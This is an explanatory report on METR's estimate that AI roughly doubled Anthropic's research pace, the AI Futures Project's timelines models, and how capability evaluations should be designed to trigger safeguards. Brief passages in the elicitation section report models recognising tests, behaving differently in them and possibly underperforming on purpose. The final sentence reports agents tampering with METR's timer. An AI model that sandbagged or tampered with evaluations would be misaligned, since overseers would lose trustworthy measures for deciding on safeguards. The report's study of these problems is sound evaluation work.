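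In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and the later Haiku card estimated 1.7 times. The 1.97 seems to have come from a different measure, and the September figure is a lower limit, so the lower figures don't mean that Anthropic slowed down after August.

After comparing her colleagues' assessment with Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have "already been crossed". METR said in its formal review of the August report only that it was plausible the models of mid-July had crossed it. The two statements are compatible because Cotra was assessing the situation in the autumn, when there were newer models.

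Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, but METR's baseline is the actual pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already writing some of Anthropic's code. If AI had made that baseline a little faster, the true acceleration due to AI would be larger than 1.9.

Accounting for causes other than AI has the opposite effect. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 by which a 1.9-times acceleration exceeds the baseline, it contributes 0.72, which makes the pace due to AI about 1.7 times the baseline. A rule that required AI alone to double the pace would therefore not be met. Anthropic's policy is less strict, since it requires only that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration, and 80% is clearly substantial. But the remaining 0.18 raises the pace that Anthropic would have reached without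 AI from 1 to 1.18, and the policy requires at least double that.

The table shows the resulting ratio for METR's central estimate and for both ends of its confidence interval. The ratios are based on an illustrative assumption that AI had already made progress 10% faster during the baseline period.

| Pace assumed without AI | Measured acceleration of 1.5 | Measured acceleration of 1.9 | Measured acceleration of 2.8 |
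|---|---|---|---|
| METR's baseline as it stands | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Raised by the 20% of the excess not due to AI | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Lowered to remove earlier AI help | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Both adjustments | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Anthropic is over the line in one of the four rows at the central estimate, in all four at the high end of the interval, and in none at the low end. The policy also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic achieved over at least three model generations without significant AI help. This could make the threshold harder to reach, because an average such as METR's baseline will usually be lower than the fastest pace within the period it covers. On the measured pace alone, the public evidence makes it plausible that Anthropic has crossed the line but doesn't establish that it has.

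However, the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, and the case for that is much stronger. Anthropic was measured at around 1.9 times its old pace, so it needs only a small further increase, and it has better assistants on the way and no obvious bottleneck. Its share prospectus changed within days of METR's report. The 2 November version warned that the company might be approaching the threshold, and the 10 November version treated it as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

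Sam McCandlish had responded to METR on 5 November, between the two filings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He mentioned METR's view that the pace could by default accelerate further, but did not say whether he shared it. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Outsiders could check the declaration in the prospectus only if that analysis stated Anthropic's baseline period, its measure of capabilities, and how much of the doubling it had already observed.

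## How do timelines models use these measurements?

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. The group, founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave METR's report as the biggest single reason.

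The group's dates come from a timelines model, which turns trends and assumptions into a probability distribution over the date of a milestone. The model runs many simulated futures with different assumptions and counts how many reach the milestone by each date. It has several milestones, which are easy to confuse:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
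| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An automated coder could still need people to choose the experiments, so it is the least demanding of the three.

### From a time horizon to an automated coder

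AI Futures Project introduced its current model in December 2025, in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model originally used METR's time horizons to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, which required five inputs.

The calculation starts from the current 80% time horizon and its doubling time. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland both initially used a doubling time of 5.5 months. In April 2026, Kokotajlo reduced his to 4 months and Lifland reduced his to 4.5 months.

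Forecasters then have to decide whether doublings of the time horizon will get quicker. An AI system that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AI is ever to match people completely, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This argument doesn't show when that starts or whether it has already started.

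The model also takes as input the time horizon that an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo's median estimate was three years of human work until April, when he cut it to one year. No experiment has tested either estimate. A company's engineers do a lot that METR's tasks leave out, such as working out what a colleague wants, so an AI system might need a very long horizon on those tasks before it could manage a much shorter but messier project.

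The last input is how much AI speeds up AI research as it improves. Suppose reaching the required horizon would take 28 months at today's pace. If AI makes progress 20% faster during the first half of the work and 60% faster during the second, the two halves take 14 / 1.2 = 11.7 months and 14 / 1.6 = 8.8 months, or about 20 months in all.

To include this feedback, the model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the software. It converts the required horizon into an amount of effective compute and simulates how fast a company would reach that amount as its chips, staff and AI assistance grow. In the model, a slowdown in building data centres therefore delays the automated coder, whereas it wouldn't affect a simple extrapolation of METR's chart.

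| Input | Where it comes from | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Present time horizon | METR's tests | Measured, with wide intervals for the newest models |
| Doubling time | METR's trend, over a period the forecaster chooses | Measured, then adjusted by judgement |
| Whether doublings get quicker | The forecaster's choice of curve | Judged |
| Horizon an automated coder needs | The forecaster's estimate | Judged |
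| Feedback from AI-assisted research | Surveys, trials and assumptions about how research works | Mostly judged |

### A worked extrapolation

Without feedback, anyone can do the calculation by hand:

months needed = log₂(required horizon / present horizon) × months per doubling

METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in March 2026. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, that is 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings. The table also starts from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, a little below the four hours that Naam reads off METR's chart for the same model.

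| Present horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 1 work-year | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 3 work-years | 8.6 | 25 months | 34 months | 60 months |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 1 work-year | 9.3 | 27 months | 37 months | 65 months |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 3 work-years | 10.9 | 32 months | 44 months | 76 months |

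Counting from March 2026, the first row gives dates from the end of 2027 to the spring of 2030. Doubling time makes the largest difference in this table. With a four-month doubling time, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about nine months, and Kokotajlo's cut in the required time horizon from three years to one subtracts about six months.

However, every row assumes a constant doubling time. The next table also starts from 16 hours, but the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes less time than the one before.

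| Each doubling takes | To reach 1 work-year | To reach 100 work-years | To reach an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 28 months | 54 months | Never |
| 10% less time | 21 months | 31 months | 40 months |
| 20% less time | 16 months | 19 months | 20 months |

How much the required time horizon affects a forecast depends on whether doublings are assumed to get faster. If every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, requiring 100 work-years for an automated coder instead of one adds more than two years to the forecast. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, it adds only three months.

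The most important choice in the model is whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks, because measurements do so little to settle it. Recent data have narrowed the plausible doubling times to between 89 days and about 4.5 months, which in the first row means 20 to 31 months. But a constant doubling time and a slowly shrinking one fit a few years of noisy horizon measurements almost equally well, and they lead to very different dates.

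### Uplift and revenue instead of horizons

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become unhappy with using time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said the method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much the growth in time horizons was accelerating. The update added two other "anchors", or ways to place the automated coder on the model's scale. One uses how much AI speeds up coding, and the other uses the leading AI company's revenue.

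In the simple version of the uplift anchor, the forecasters subtract 1 from the uplift, because 1x means that AI makes no difference, and assume that the remaining gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

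| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift of an automated coder | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months |

The second row uses the uplift that the full model gives for an automated coder in its median case. This adds only four months, which shows the main advantage of this anchor: people can disagree about how much uplift an automated coder would give without changing the date much. The estimate of present uplift affects the date far more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound, based on METR's trial of late 2025, in which many developers refused to work without AI. His 2x also takes account of a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the uplift to all AI research labour at 1.7x.

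The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, or 12-fold, which is a doubling every two months. Part of the rise came from the Mythos model, which was above Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five, partly because colleagues thought growth was slower.

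Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If that bias has grown with their enthusiasm as the models improved, the estimated doubling time is too short, and METR's work on surveys gives little reason to assume that the bias has stayed constant. This anchor therefore replaces a well-measured quantity with a poorly measured one, though it is clearer what level the new quantity must reach.

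Revenue is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of research progress. Lifland and his colleagues found that the leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. A forecaster extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. If the guess is ten times today's revenue, the company would reach it in 12 months if it grew tenfold a year, or about 15 months if it grew sixfold. The forecasters' median prediction was five- to sevenfold growth a year, because they expected Anthropic's tenfold growth to slow soon. Revenue can also rise because a company raises its margins or moves chips from research to serving customers, neither of which brings an automated coder closer.

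Each forecaster weights the three anchors, and the model combines the results. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him almost the same date, and took this as some reason for more confidence. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its authors may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, though they tried not to look at the results before setting their inputs. Lifland did see results from the simple uplift model before setting his.

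The August version also corrected two errors in the feedback that had made the model too fast. In the old version, a company benefited from better algorithms immediately, but in practice it must first train a new AI model. The old version also treated today's pace as the pace people would reach without AI. If AI is already helping, part of the recent growth in horizons came from that help, so adding AI's speed-up on top of today's pace counts that help twice.

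Finally, the forecasters adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third author, lowers the chance of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by 2035. Kokotajlo makes only small adjustments.

### How the dates moved in 2026

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
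|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None published |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None published |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, so the change in November was larger than the table shows. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. In November, the forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

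The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's range, with the same probabilities, was narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to new measurements. METR had released its new task suite and tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which all kept to the fast trend since 2024. The forecasters shortened their doubling times mainly because of these results. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he assumes an automated coder needs. He did so because Opus 4.6 impressed him, as no test had shown what horizon is required.

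The simple extrapolation gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Shortening each of the 10.9 remaining doublings from 5.5 months to 4 removes about 16 months, and lowering the requirement removes another six. This suggests that most of the April change came from the faster trend. So does the similar shift in Lifland's median, since the update mentions a lower requirement only for Kokotajlo. However, Opus 4.6 influenced both inputs, and its horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

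In August the forecasters changed almost everything about their method, but their predicted dates moved only a little. This is mildly reassuring, because a forecast that depended heavily on one method should have moved when they added other methods.

The November change began with METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and its guess that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. From these, Lifland and his colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

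They responded with several separate forecasts of the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
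| Keep only the simulated futures in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they could underestimate how fast AI will progress. They are also not independent, because the index and the reported uplift both come from Anthropic, and the first and last methods rely on METR's study of Anthropic.

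The February 2027 date needs particular caution because it comes from the fewer than 4% of simulated futures in which the speed-up is 1.7 or more. The forecasters considered the assumptions behind those futures unlikely in August. In a typical one, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026, but OpenAI's researchers reported that autumn that agents still lacked research taste. On the other hand, Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, though only on research questions with checkable answers.

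When the forecasters kept only futures that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures they had kept before. One extra data point changed the dates noticeably, which is a sign of how little data there is.

The new dates also depend on METR's uncertain estimate of the acceleration. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of the excess, the speed-up from AI would then be 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. At the other end of METR's range, a threefold acceleration would imply a speed-up from AI of 2.6 under the same assumption.

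Reactions varied even among people who worry about fast progress. In a later post, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought the new forecasts had moved in the right direction, but that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described many of the forecasts' premises as hotly contested and noted that the forecasters belong to a small circle. Neither readers nor forecasters can check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate.

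### Critics of the original AI 2027 model

*Timelines Forecast*, published with the 2025 scenario AI 2027, used a simpler model to predict when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the AI company's best engineer. Its first method estimated the time horizon and reliability such a system would need on METR's tasks, and when AI would reach them.

Readers objected that the forecast departed from METR's plain exponential. If doublings keep getting quicker, the starting horizon has almost no effect on the forecast, even though it is the most carefully measured input. With a first doubling of four months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at 16 hours or at one minute.

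The *AI 2027* team replied in an online forum discussion that they had put some probability on both kinds of curve, and that new models were already above the exponential trend. They also said they had nearly finished the scenario before METR published its trend. Putting some probability on both curves is a fair answer to anyone who thought they had simply assumed the faster one, but the date still depends on how much probability they gave each curve, which is another judgement.

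FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the timelines forecast but disagreed with its conclusion. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) presented the company's dissent the same April. Six months later, FutureSearch (2025) wrote that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

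The authors later accepted part of the criticism. Their December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had, largely because it included less speed-up from AI before that point. METR's November finding then pointed the other way, toward more of this early speed-up. The correction may still have been right given the evidence in 2025, but it made the model a worse fit for 2026.

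Outside critics mostly dispute the inference from test results to real work. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that people had misread METR's trend as a prediction of AGI (AI that could replace most workers) within five years. On METR's messiness scale of 0 to 16, its tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI's ability to do messier tasks might also improve more slowly, just as wind turbines have fallen in price more slowly than computer chips.

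Naam makes a similar argument with company records. By his estimate, the original scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100, although he credits the forecasters with warning that benchmark times and real times could differ a lot. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings at four months each, so if the gap stays constant, the scenario is a little over two years early. The scenario would be wrong altogether only if the gap keeps growing, as Naam also argues, but that is the weaker part of his case.

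### Economic inputs

Forecasters can also model progress from the inputs to research, as economists do, instead of from task length. Suppose AI does all the research on software, so doubling the software's quality doubles the research effort on the same chips, and the first doubling takes six months. Suppose also that ideas get harder to find. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 6 × 1.5 / 2 = 4.5 months, the third 3.4 and the fourth 2.5. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the first three doublings take 6, 7.5 and 9.4 months, and progress slows despite full automation.

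The accelerating case is called a software-only singularity, because it needs no additional chips. Lifland and colleagues report that, if it occurs, a toy model by Tom Davidson of Forethought gives superintelligence in around a year, and they take this to mean a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Most of the disagreement is about whether it would occur, which depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. METR's time horizon measurements don't show this, however accurate they are.

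The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration over the past year. If AI caused half of that acceleration instead of 80%, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.45 rather than 1.7.

### How earlier forecasts scored

Kokotajlo's first detailed forecast was a 2021 blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged it remarkably accurate for something written before ChatGPT, though the blog's author worked on AI 2027 and so isn't a neutral judge. *Introducing AI 2027* also lists three misses. Two events happened sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. The third miss was a predicted wave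 of AI propaganda that never arrived.

His date for AGI has moved in both directions. It was 2027 in early 2024, 2028 when the scenario came out, and the end of 2029 by August 2025. His three revisions in 2026 then moved his dates earlier. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but changes this large within two years suggest that any single date deserves less confidence than the argument behind it.

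In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project also compared each quantity with its path in the 2025 scenario to estimate how fast reality was moving along that path. At a pace of 75%, something the scenario put 12 months away takes 16 months. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% by averaging across categories. Averaging individual predictions instead gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

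By August they put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but they had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. They thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had described that period well. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, because it had China merging its AI projects into one, which hadn't happened. Their worst numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

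AI's effect on research speed was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario in August. In November, after METR's report, the same forecasters judged it five months ahead. AI research can't have sped up that much in three months, so most of the change in their estimate must have come from better information about what was already happening inside one company.

METR's own trend has a clearer record. In its 2025 study, METR extrapolated that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The study's seven-month doubling time, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, implied a horizon of about 6.6 hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, had a horizon of about a work week, roughly six times longer. METR measured it on a newer set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but progress was faster than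 the extrapolation, which many people in 2025 had considered too aggressive.

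## How should an evaluation be designed to trigger a decision?

A company deciding whether to strengthen its safeguards has to act on the evidence it has, whereas forecasters can revise a date when new evidence arrives, as the AI Futures Project did three times in 2026. The consequences are serious if the company strengthens its safeguards unnecessarily or fails to when it should.

Suppose a company has promised to tighten its security once its models can do all the work of its research staff. Its newest model completes six of 20 research engineering tasks, and the company announces that the model is below the threshold. This conclusion depends on four assumptions, any of which could be wrong on its own: that the tasks represent the staff's work well, that the testers got the model's best performance, that the result will hold until the next test, and that the threshold marks the point where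 the danger begins.

### Whether the tasks represent the capability

In a 2025 call for proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked for tests with "construct validity", meaning that high-scoring models do well at the real work and low-scoring models do badly. A test that is informative in only one of these directions is much easier to build.

Easy tasks can show that a model is below the threshold. For example, a model that can't repair a broken training script certainly couldn't replace a research staff. But many models that can repair one still couldn't run a research programme. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model could replace the staff, and that every model that capable would pass the easy test, as would half of the others. Failing the test would lower the chance to zero, but passing it would raise the chance only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or 18%.

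If a model completed a very hard task without help, such as a long, original research project, that would be strong evidence that it had crossed the threshold, but a model that failed might be only slightly below the threshold. Open Philanthropy wanted more tests of this kind, with tasks that take world-class experts days or longer and leave the model to work out the steps itself.

Most AI research benchmarks, including RE-Bench, are relatively easy. Once a model passes all the easy tests, the company can no longer use them to show that the model is below the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that the model has crossed it. Anthropic was in this position in February 2026, when it relied on a staff survey.

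*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on how developers test for severe risks, describes one way to choose the tasks. Experts identify a "bottleneck", an ability without which the harm couldn't happen, and testers check whether the model has it. This works only if the experts choose correctly. For example, a company might treat research taste as the bottleneck for automated research, then find that a model with poor taste speeds up research anyway by trying hundreds of ideas cheaply. Two models can also make up for each other's weaknesses, which testers will miss if they test each one alone.

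### Whether testers saw the model's best

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much a model's score depends on elicitation. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Anyone who had set the safety limit at 50% would have judged the model safe after the first test.

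Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish that a model has a capability, but never that it lacks one. OpenAI partly agrees. Its framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Taken strictly, this would mean that no test could support the conclusion that a model has not yet reached a threshold.

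A failure after serious effort is still evidence, and its strength depends on the effort. In the easy test example, if poor tools cause 30% of the models that should pass to fail, a failure lowers the official's estimate from 10% to about 5%, not to zero. A company that reports a low score should therefore report the tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and whether better tools, more computing or more attempts were still raising the score when testing stopped. If so, the testers hadn't reached the model's limit.

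In evaluations of biological weapons risk, testers try to match the effort a realistic attacker would make. For automated research, the relevant users are the developer's own engineers, who have full access to the model, plenty of compute and months to improve the tools around it. An outside evaluator with a few weeks of ordinary access will probably get less out of the model than those engineers eventually will.

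A model could also deliberately underperform. Chan and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Further training on good answers may bring out a hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can't supply those answers for abilities beyond their own. The Frontier Model Forum suggests investigating unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones. In AI research, companies can also compare a model's scores with its daily work. If it fails test tasks that it regularly completes for staff, either the test is flawed or the model is deliberately underperforming.

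### How early the alarm must sound

Even an accurate result goes out of date as developers release new models and improve the tools for old ones. The company also needs time to respond. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level, the company doesn't discover that its models have passed that level until the next test, and only then does it start building safeguards. The measured quantity keeps growing throughout:

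growth = 2^((months between tests + months to build safeguards) / doubling time in months)

If the quantity doubles every four months, tests run every three months and safeguards take six months to build, the quantity can grow about 4.8-fold (2^(9/4)) in the nine months between the last test below the trigger and the completion of the safeguards. The trigger must therefore be set at about one-fifth of the dangerous level. Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 200 hours, so the trigger is 42 hours. A model that scores 41 hours in January doesn't reach it. By April the horizon is 69 hours, and work on the safeguards begins. They are ready in October, when the horizon has reached 195 hours.

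| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Growth to allow for | Alarm level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 6 months | 4.8-fold | 21% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 6 months | 3.4-fold | 30% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 8-fold | 12.5% |
| 4 months | 3 months | Already built | 1.7-fold | 59% |
| 7 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.4-fold | 41% |
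| 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | 23-fold | 4% |

Building the safeguards in advance helps much more than testing every month. Running and analysing the tests also takes time, and at a four-month doubling time, each extra two weeks adds about 9% to the growth.

The last row is the most worrying for AI research because, if AI is speeding up research, the doubling time may shrink just as models approach the threshold. A margin designed to last nine months at a four-month doubling time would last only four and a half months if the doubling time fell to two months.

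Companies' published testing schedules vary. According to METR, Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, and Microsoft has committed to a first round of tests at least every six months. If performance doubled every four months, a sixfold rise would take more than ten months, so Naver's quarterly test would always come first. At that rate, Microsoft's models could improve 2.8-fold between tests.

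In November 2025, METR used a margin of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged that further development would pose low risk even on an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months, though it couldn't rule out a significant break in the trend. With a four-month doubling time, six months of growth would take the central estimate to 7.6 hours and the top of the range to 16.5 hours. Four months later, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That model came from another company and METR used a newer set of tasks, so the result doesn't show that METR was wrong about OpenAI. But an extrapolation from the central estimate would have badly underestimated how good the best models had become.

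All these calculations assume smooth growth. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a new training method or better tools could produce the dangerous ability at the same time as the ability meant to serve as its warning sign. No margin would help in that case, though a larger one does help with small jumps.

### Error bars and false alarms

Measurement uncertainty widens the margin further. If the true value could be twice the measured one, the alarm has to be set at half the level. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the top of its confidence interval was 66 hours, 5.5 times as high. Multiplying the earlier margin of 4.8 by 5.5 gives a margin of 26. If the danger begins at 200 hours, the alarm has to be set at a measured 7.6 hours instead of 42, and Opus 4.6 would have set it off.

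If the central estimates are right, that alarm comes about ten months too early. OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly added about 20% to its computing costs. At a similar rate, ten unnecessary months of monitoring would cost as much as two months of the original computing. The company might also delay useful products and fall behind less careful competitors. After several false alarms, its staff may stop taking them seriously or press for a higher threshold.

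More frequent testing can make false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 19% with four tests and 46% with monthly tests. In practice, the same faulty tasks would distort every test, so the errors wouldn't be independent and repeating the test wouldn't average them out.

Companies can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding in stages. An early alarm could lead only to closer testing and initial work on safeguards, while restrictions on the model's use could wait for a later alarm. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence, in which automated tests take days and closer assessments can take a couple of weeks. It says developers may choose to examine too many models because missing a dangerous one is worse than doing an unnecessary test. This reasoning is clearly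 right when an alarm leads to more testing, but less clearly right when it halts development.

### Where the danger begins

The 200-hour threshold in these examples is invented, and real thresholds aren't much better founded. Chan and colleagues observe that benchmark scores can show AI getting closer to automating research without showing how far away automation is. An error in the threshold matters as much as an error in the measurement. If the danger begins at 100 hours instead of 200, the company loses four months of warning.

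Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to set thresholds for biological and cyber risks by estimating the expected harm. They considered this not feasible for automated research because it has no precedent. Instead, they looked for a threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted, and proposed AI progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months.

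They chose these numbers because a year at double the usual pace produces one extra year of progress, and so do three months at five times the pace. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, its threshold is roughly equivalent to Anthropic's. But agreement among companies is not evidence that the threshold is right, since they could all have set it too high.

### One number or several indicators

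Anterola and colleagues applied their rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read off a chart in Anthropic's documentation. Mythos scored 161 on Anthropic's capabilities index, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the 16.4 points a year of earlier Claude models, which is below the rule's threshold. Measured from Opus 4.6 instead, the pace was 3.3 times the baseline, but that period is too short for the rule.

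Anyone with the scores can repeat this calculation in a few minutes, and a company would find it hard to dismiss the result. The rule also doesn't require METR's least certain judgement, which was how much of the acceleration AI had caused. Anterola and colleagues argue that much faster progress may call for stronger safeguards whatever its cause. They also insist on a fixed baseline period, because a moving baseline would rise along with gradual acceleration and might never show a break in the trend.

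Under this rule, however, a company could progress at four times its old pace for a year, gaining three extra years of progress, without crossing the line. Counting the extra progress directly would close this gap. A company could also lower its measured pace by postponing a release, though Anterola and colleagues suggest auditors could detect this. The measured pace is also always somewhat out of date, because a new model's score reflects progress made before that model could help with research.

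Chan and colleagues favour several indicators, but how much this helps depends on how the company combines them. Suppose there are three independent indicators, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real crossing:

| The alarm sounds when | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator is over its limit | 10% | 20% |
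| Any of the three is over | 27% | 1% |
| At least two are over | 3% | 10% |
| All three are over | 0.1% | 49% |

Requiring two out of three indicators to show that a threshold has been crossed reduces both false alarms and missed crossings. Requiring all three would miss about half of real crossings, so a company that waits for every indicator will often act too late. These estimates assume more independence than real indicators have. A staff survey, an automation index and a benchmark run by the same company may all be wrong for the same reason, and then the second and third add little information.

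### Fixed rules and expert judgement

A company can apply a rule written in advance to its evidence, or leave the decision to experts. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue for rules. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34%, for Anthropic, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause in development, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell later whether it kept its word.

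Judgement is most valuable when a test goes wrong unexpectedly. The Frontier Model Forum says that writing down the method and scoring criteria beforehand can stop testers from adjusting them to get the answer they want. But it also says that testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it, and a strict rule would force them to use a result they know is bad. For example, METR discovered that agents were tampering with its timer.

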